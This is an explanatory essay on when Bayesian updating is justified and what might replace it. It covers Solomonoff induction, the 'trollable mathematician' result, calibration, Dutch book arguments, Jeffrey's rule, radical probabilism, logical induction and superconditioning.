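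The best defence of the Bayesian is that she can predict well even if all her hypotheses are false. Think of her hypotheses as experts, and her probabilities as how much she trusts each one. If an expert starts with probability 1/2^k, her total loss will never exceed that expert's by more than k bits, however many predictions she makes. This guarantee is weak with the two hypotheses about the coin, because it only keeps her within 1 bit of the better of two bad experts. It is far more valuable with the Solomonoff prior, which includes every computable method of prediction. Demski grants that Solomonoff induction, which updates this prior by Bayes' rule, predicts almost as well as any computable method even if the universe is uncomputable.

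The guarantee covers only total loss. Demski and Garrabrant warn that, without realizability, a Bayesian's probabilities may still oscillate forever, and her estimates of hidden causes may be bad. The existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well assume realizability.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, every second digit of a sequence copies the one before it, and an adversary chooses the rest. A person would soon spot the pattern, but for some such sequences Solomonoff induction never becomes reliably confident of the copies. This is compatible with the guarantee, since Solomonoff induction can make up the loss on the other digits. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this particular failure. The example is a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether a real agent would ever meet one like it.

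### Misleading a mathematician with true proofs

Demski told the reader who asked about 0.500001 that he was more worried about adversaries and mathematics. If a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements are computable, they can't agree with everything that follows from a reasonably rich set of axioms. So if she conditions on proofs as evidence, none of her hypotheses is correct.

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how badly this can turn out. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Suppose you give an unproved statement A a probability of 1/2. A troll looks for a theorem B to which you give a probability of at most 1/2, conditional on A. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise your probabilities would provide a program that separates provable statements from refutable ones, which is impossible.

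The troll then proves to you that A implies B, which is true because B is a theorem. The proof rules out "A and not B", which had at least half of A's probability, and leaves "not A" untouched. If A started at 1/2 and loses exactly half of its probability, it is left with 1/4 against 1/2 for "not A", so its probability falls to 1/3 after renormalizing. Repeating the trick takes it to 1/5 and then 1/9. To push it back up, the troll does the same with "not A". The troll can move your probability for A to almost any value, as many times as it likes, by proving only true statements.

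Demski hadn't found a good way to model an agent that protects itself by predicting what the troll will show it, and in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* he sketches a result that rules out some of the possible approaches. He worries less about actual trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next.

But not every Bayesian is vulnerable. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Demski presents a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat. It treats true statements as a series of random draws with fixed probabilities, skipping any statement that contradicts earlier ones by elementary logic. If a statement has a 1 per cent chance of coming up in each draw, its probability can't fall below 1 per cent until something rules it out, because it could always come up next. Eisenstat's prior also converges, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which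 you see the proofs.

This refutes any claim that computable Bayesians must be trollable, but the protection is limited. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version, noted that the chances on the list can't add up to more than 1. At most 100 statements can have a 1 per cent chance each, so a troll can still push the probabilities of almost all the others between 1 and 99 per cent. A Bayesian with this prior also never learns that somebody is selecting the proofs. Demski has called it "a pretty dumb prior" and argues that any other prior that avoids the problem will be similarly dumb.

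### Calibration

The last justification is that you are calibrated, or can easily become so. It requires only that your probabilities match long-run frequencies, not that any hypothesis is true or that one is best.

Calibration is a modest achievement. Demski's example is the sequence 010101…, which someone might mistake for flips of a fair coin. She gives "1" a probability of 1/2 each time, and half the digits are 1s, so she is calibrated even though she has missed an obvious pattern. She can't improve her bets just by becoming bolder or more cautious, whereas someone who always says 1/3 is miscalibrated and can.

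Calibration would also help with the fair coin. When the Bayesian with two hypotheses says that heads is about 2/3 likely, it comes up only half the time. She could notice this from her record and start saying 1/2, without thinking of the fair-coin hypothesis. The best case Demski can make for calibration is that you can fairly easily adjust your numbers even when a new idea is hard to find. But the adjustment isn't a Bayesian update, so being able to make it doesn't vindicate updating.

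Philip Dawid proved in "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982) that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making her next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The Bayesian with two hypotheses is therefore certain of this, but she is wrong. Demski says you can believe you are miscalibrated without knowing in which direction. Dawid's theorem rules this out for a perfectly coherent forecaster with regular feedback, but not for people.

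An adversary who knows your forecast in advance can always keep you from becoming calibrated, by choosing 0 whenever you give "1" a probability of at least 1/2, and choosing 1 otherwise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's "Asymptotic Calibration" (1998) shows that you can avoid this by choosing your forecasts partly at random. If the adversary can't foresee the random choice, you can come as close to calibration as you like on any sequence. Their method uses the record of past forecasts and outcomes, without a prior or Bayes' rule.

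Demski objects that calibration is computationally difficult, although he doesn't cite a result. In 2012, Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade showed that an efficient method for a variant called weak calibration would also find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which computer scientists generally thought impossible. The difficulty comes from forecasts with many possible outcomes, and yes-or-no questions are much easier. A person who improves her rain forecasts by keeping a chart has therefore learned little about whether she could calibrate all her beliefs together.

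## Which changes of belief are rational if Bayesian updating is not compulsory?

Philosophers have another argument for Bayesian updating, which needs no assumption about how good your hypotheses are. They argue that if you plan to depart from Bayes' rule, you are open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each acceptable to you, that together guarantee you a loss.

Take the two fair coins again. You think there is a 3/4 chance that at least one lands heads. If that is all you learn, Bayes' rule gives two heads a probability of 1/3. Suppose you plan to move to 1/2 instead, and a bookie knows your plan. He can offer you three deals:

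- Today he buys from you, for $8, a ticket worth $24 if both coins land heads. If neither does, the sale is off and you return his $8.
- Also today, he offers you a bet in which you win $1 if at least one coin lands heads and lose $3 if neither does.
- If you learn that at least one coin landed heads, he sells the ticket back to you for $12.

Each deal is fair by the probabilities you hold when you accept it, but you end up $3 poorer whether or not there is a head. If there is at least one, you lose $4 on the ticket and win back $1, and if there are none, you lose $3 on the bet.

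In his LessWrong post "Radical Probabilism", Demski objects that the bookie has to know in advance how you will update. If he couldn't tell whether you would move up to 1/2 or down to 1/6, he wouldn't know whether to buy or sell the ticket today. A Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault in your beliefs, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't expose one. So Demski thinks the argument applies only to people who know how they will update. Even for them, it supports Bayes' rule only if evidence is always certain. Without that assumption, it shows only that a planned change must be rigid.

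### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

Suppose your probability for A moves to some number c, short of certainty, while your probabilities conditional on A and on not-A stay the same, as rigidity requires. Your new probability for any B must then be:

P′(B) = c·P(B|A) + (1−c)·P(B|¬A)

This is Jeffrey's rule, and Bayesian updating is the special case where c is 1. Yablo illustrates the need for it with an example adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. You half-remember an incident with a horse on your fifth birthday. You are 55 per cent sure that you are remembering a fall, and the other possibility is that you are remembering only the fear of falling. If you are remembering only the fear, there is still a 20 per cent chance that you fell. The rule gives a fall a probability of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.64. If the memory sharpens and you become 77 per cent sure that you are remembering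 a fall, the probability rises to 0.82. Someone who could update only on certainties would have to ignore the memory until it was perfectly clear.

An awkward feature of Jeffrey's rule is that the order of updates matters. In Demski's example, A and B are positively correlated, and you first move B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6.

| | Both | A only | B only | Neither | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
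| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Move B to 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Then move A to 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Two 60:40 ratios instead | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

B ends up at 0.62 and A at 0.60, and reversing the order of the updates would swap these values. The first update already raised A to 0.56, so the second needs only a small increase to bring A to 0.6, and this raises B only slightly.

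The last row of the table uses *virtual evidence*, a technique that Judea Pearl recommended over Jeffrey's rule. You state how strongly the evidence favours B, here by 60 to 40, rather than what your final probability should be, and multiply your odds by that ratio. Since multiplication gives the same result in any order, the probabilities of A and B both end up at 0.66 whichever update comes first.

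Virtual evidence is useful when you can't inspect or interpret the evidence yourself. Demski imagines asking two experts whether humans or ancient aliens made an artefact. A metallurgist says her test results are four times as likely if humans made it, and an anthropologist says the style is twice as likely if aliens did. Together, their opinions favour humans by 2 to 1, so if your odds were 3 to 1 on humans, they are now 6 to 1. To combine the opinions this way, you have to judge that they are independent of each other and of what you already knew.

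Neither method specifies where its numbers come from. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a tablecloth in a dim room. One glance raises your probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second glance from the same spot should change almost nothing, whereas an equally blurry look from another angle should count for more. Jeffrey's rule with c = 0.6 leaves you at 0.6 both times, which is wrong for the new angle. The first glance multiplied your odds by a ratio of 3.5 to 1, and applying that ratio again takes you to 0.84, which is wrong for the repeated glance. To choose the right number, you need to know how the two experiences are related, and your probabilities about tablecloths don't contain that information.

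The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put this problem to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz writes that Jeffrey never solved it. Schwarz thinks that Jeffrey's theory therefore risks requiring only that your beliefs be coherent at each moment, without constraining how they change.

### Changes you cannot plan

Jeffrey saw his rule as a small step. He also wanted to allow changes that aren't rigid, which Demski calls *fluid* updates. You might already plan to conclude that you are hallucinating if little green men land in your garden. But if someone showed you a convincing proof that P = NP (that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve), you might not know what to think until you had considered it carefully.

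Demski imagines an opponent who defends the orthodox view and wants to build an artificial intelligence. The opponent argues that a machine needs a formula for updating, and that any formula is predictable. By the Dutch book argument, predictable updates must be rigid, so fluid updates seem useless to an engineer. Demski answers that a machine can follow a fixed formula without being able to predict the result, because it hasn't finished the calculation. Before you factored 8,051, you knew exactly what procedure you would use, but not what you would believe afterwards. Demski says he can't imagine being very interested in fluid updates without this motivation, and is amazed that Jeffrey reached the idea without it.

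As Yablo's coins showed earlier, ordinary observation can call for such changes too. Add a third fair coin, Cleo's, to Al's and Betty's, and suppose you have bet that all three will land heads. You then learn for certain that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If you read this on a sign, your chance of winning rises from 1/8 to 1/6, as Bayes' rule requires. If you see one of the two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, your chance is 1/4. If you twice glimpse one of the two coins lying heads up, and think it equally likely that you saw the same coin twice or both coins, your chance is 3/8.

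A Bayesian could restrict updating to evidence that gives no hint of how it came to be true. Yablo considers this restriction empty, because you can identify such evidence only if you already know what your new probabilities should be. He prefers to assign probabilities to the things you may have been looking at, and to average over them much as Jeffrey does. This handles his coins, but it doesn't apply to Demski's main case, in which you haven't been looking at anything.

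### What still counts as irrational

Radical probabilism allows almost any single change of belief, except raising a probability from zero. But it restricts what you can expect your future beliefs to be.

Your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you may have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose you give X a probability of 0.70 but expect to give it 0.60 tomorrow, on average. A bookie sells you, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. He also pays you 60 cents for a promise to pay him your new probability for X, in dollars, tomorrow. Tomorrow he uses that payment to buy back the ticket at your new price, and he keeps 10 cents. Unlike the bookie with the two coins, he doesn't need to know which way your probability will move, only what you expect it to be on average, which is one of your present beliefs.

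Demski adds that you should follow Bayes' rule on average, although he warns that this may need extra conditions. Suppose you will see how the left coin lands and then hear whether there was at least one head. If there was, the chance that you saw heads on the left is 2/3, in which case you will give two heads a probability of 1/2. If you saw tails, you will give it 0. The average is 1/3, the probability Bayes' rule gives, though you will never hold that probability yourself.

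These averages don't rule out everything that they should. Imagine a pill that moves your probability for X from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6 at random. The average is still 0.5, but you have no reason to care what the pill makes you believe. Demski therefore describes a stronger condition, self-trust:

Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) = y) = y

Here m is later than n. If you found out that you would give X a probability of y after more thought, you would give it y now. You wouldn't do this for the pill, since learning that it will make you give X a probability of 0.6 is no evidence for X. In "Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism", Brian Skyrms proved that self-trust holds in his formal version of radical probabilism for any y that you think possible.

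A radical probabilist has to decide which of her future beliefs count as the product of her own thinking. Demski says that she trusts a "virtuous epistemic process", not just whatever she happens to believe next. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, Demski admitted that it doesn't, and that it is his view of the sensible way to interpret them. The formal theory would also allow her to regard the pill as part of her reasoning.

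Finally, your beliefs must converge. Suppose your probability for X keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, forever. A trader can buy a ticket on X from you for 40 cents whenever your probability is low and sell it back for 60 cents when it is high, making 20 cents each time. The swings could stop and leave him with a worthless ticket, so he isn't guaranteed a profit as he would be with an ordinary Dutch book. But he never risks more than 40 cents, and his winnings grow without limit if the swings continue.

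Skyrms argued for convergence in a different way. If your present belief always equals your expected future belief, your successive probabilities form a martingale, and by a classical theorem, bounded martingales converge with probability 1. Sandy Zabell showed in "It All Adds Up" (2002) that the argument still works with weaker axioms of probability that some subjectivists prefer. But the probability in this theorem is your own. The Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin meets the condition and is certain she will settle on one of them, but she never does. To guarantee that she would settle, one has to rule out vulnerability to the 40-cent trader, which requires a different standard from the traditional Dutch book.

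### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplies such a standard. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for logical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. Each day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders can see the past and present prices and place orders.

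A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible profits don't. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The traditional Dutch book argument doesn't limit the bookie's computing time, so a bookie can beat you by knowing a theorem that you don't, and only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

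Self-reference could make it impossible to set prices. For example, a statement might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into a single "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader wouldn't trade. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter companion paper, states the resulting theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of deduction.

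Each constraint on belief holds because some trader would profit if it were violated. The trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 is easy to compute, so a logical inductor's probability for each statement must converge. Other traders would profit from poor calibration. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given one of them is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

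Self-trust holds only in a weaker form, in which a logical inductor trusts its future prices when it conditions on them approximately. If you learned that tomorrow's price of the self-referential statement would be exactly 49 cents, you would know that the statement was true and should give it a probability of 1, not 0.49. A logical inductor also doesn't trust whatever its computer will print tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the calculation. Demski adds that two logical inductors may never trust each other about statements that can't be proved or disproved, however long they run.

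These guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm is extremely slow and doesn't direct its computation toward particular questions, so it may neglect one you need answered now. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim, and no exceptions, also ought to become certain of it, but no computable method can do this in general while being logically consistent in the limit.

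### What is left without logical induction?

A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* argued that radical probabilism contributes very little of its own. In the commenter's view, everything depends on which bookies count, and that depends on what the agent could have known. Working out what the agent could have known requires a theory of knowledge, which radical probabilism was supposed to provide. The commenter also noticed that Demski's arguments for convergence and calibration depend on logical induction. If radical probabilism is merely a more permissive version of Bayesianism, it can't guarantee anything Bayesianism doesn't.

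Demski accepted the last point. He had called radical probabilism a pure generalization while also deriving new requirements from it, and he now described it as "mostly a generalization". He said he uses it as a "gateway drug" because logical induction is hard to explain intuitively.

A commenter suggested that Dutch books contribute nothing even to logical induction, since one could simply have asked what a realistic agent can know and built an algorithm that knows it. Demski disagreed, replying that the betting criterion came first and that the idea of avoiding Dutch books soon led to the algorithm. The criterion also explains why the algorithm has so many good properties, which would otherwise be a disorganized list.

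This is a good defence of logical induction, but the commenter is still mostly right about radical probabilism. Without a particular theory of which bookies count, you may change your mind in almost any way, as long as you don't expect to move in a particular direction. Demski's complaint that Bayesians can oscillate forever therefore supports logical induction rather than just dropping assumptions.

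### Is every update Bayesian after all?

A Bayesian can also reply that the supposed alternatives are Bayesian updates on propositions we forgot to include. In one sense this is almost always true. Suppose you move from 0.5 to 0.8 on X for no reason you can state. We can invent a proposition E that is four times as likely if X is true as if X is false, and conditioning on E gives exactly 0.8.

Diaconis and Zabell proved the general result in 1982, and philosophers now call it *superconditioning*. If you distinguish finitely many possibilities, you can represent any change in your probabilities as conditioning in a larger space of events, unless the change raises the probability of some possibility from zero. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) extends this to all the changes you might make, taken together. If you could end up with any of several sets of probabilities, a single larger space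 can represent them all if and only if your present probabilities are a weighted average of them. For example, such a space exists if your probability for an event is 0.5 and might move to 0.4 or 0.8, but not if it might move only to 0.6 or 0.8.

This condition is nearly the same as the first constraint on radical probabilists, that present belief must equal expected future belief. A radical probabilist who satisfies it therefore looks from the outside like a Bayesian who can express more propositions. But the random pill's effect on belief satisfies it too, so the pill could also pass for evidence. Huttegger gives a stranger case, in which you will adopt one of two sets of beliefs tomorrow, and each assigns a 90 per cent chance to your having adopted the other. You can represent even this as conditioning. He concludes that superconditioning is at best necessary for rational learning, since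 the added propositions may be mathematical artefacts.

Demski accepts the mathematics but replies that we are no longer using Bayes' rule to calculate the answer. In the example above, we chose the ratio of four to one because we already knew that the answer was 0.8. Yablo similarly dismisses such reconstructions as just-so stories, which can't guide someone who is still deciding what to think.

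The reply fails if the agent already had the extra propositions beforehand. Schwarz describes a robot that has an arbitrary tag for each signal its sensors can produce, and prior probabilities for getting each tag in different surroundings. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the tag and conditions on it. It needs no theory of its own wiring, and it can recognize a second glance at the tablecloth as a repeat of the first. For sensory evidence, this gives the orthodox Bayesian a proposition to condition on, which Jeffrey thought impossible.

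The same approach could be applied to thinking by giving the robot a tag for each answer that its factoring program might print. Demski argues against this from how a logical inductor works. It sets its new prices where the demands of many traders balance, and there may be several such points. The inductor has no prior beliefs about which one it will reach, and Demski says that giving it some would make its later beliefs wrong. He told a reader that his view really depended on this, and that he didn't know how to motivate the view except through uncertainty about logic.
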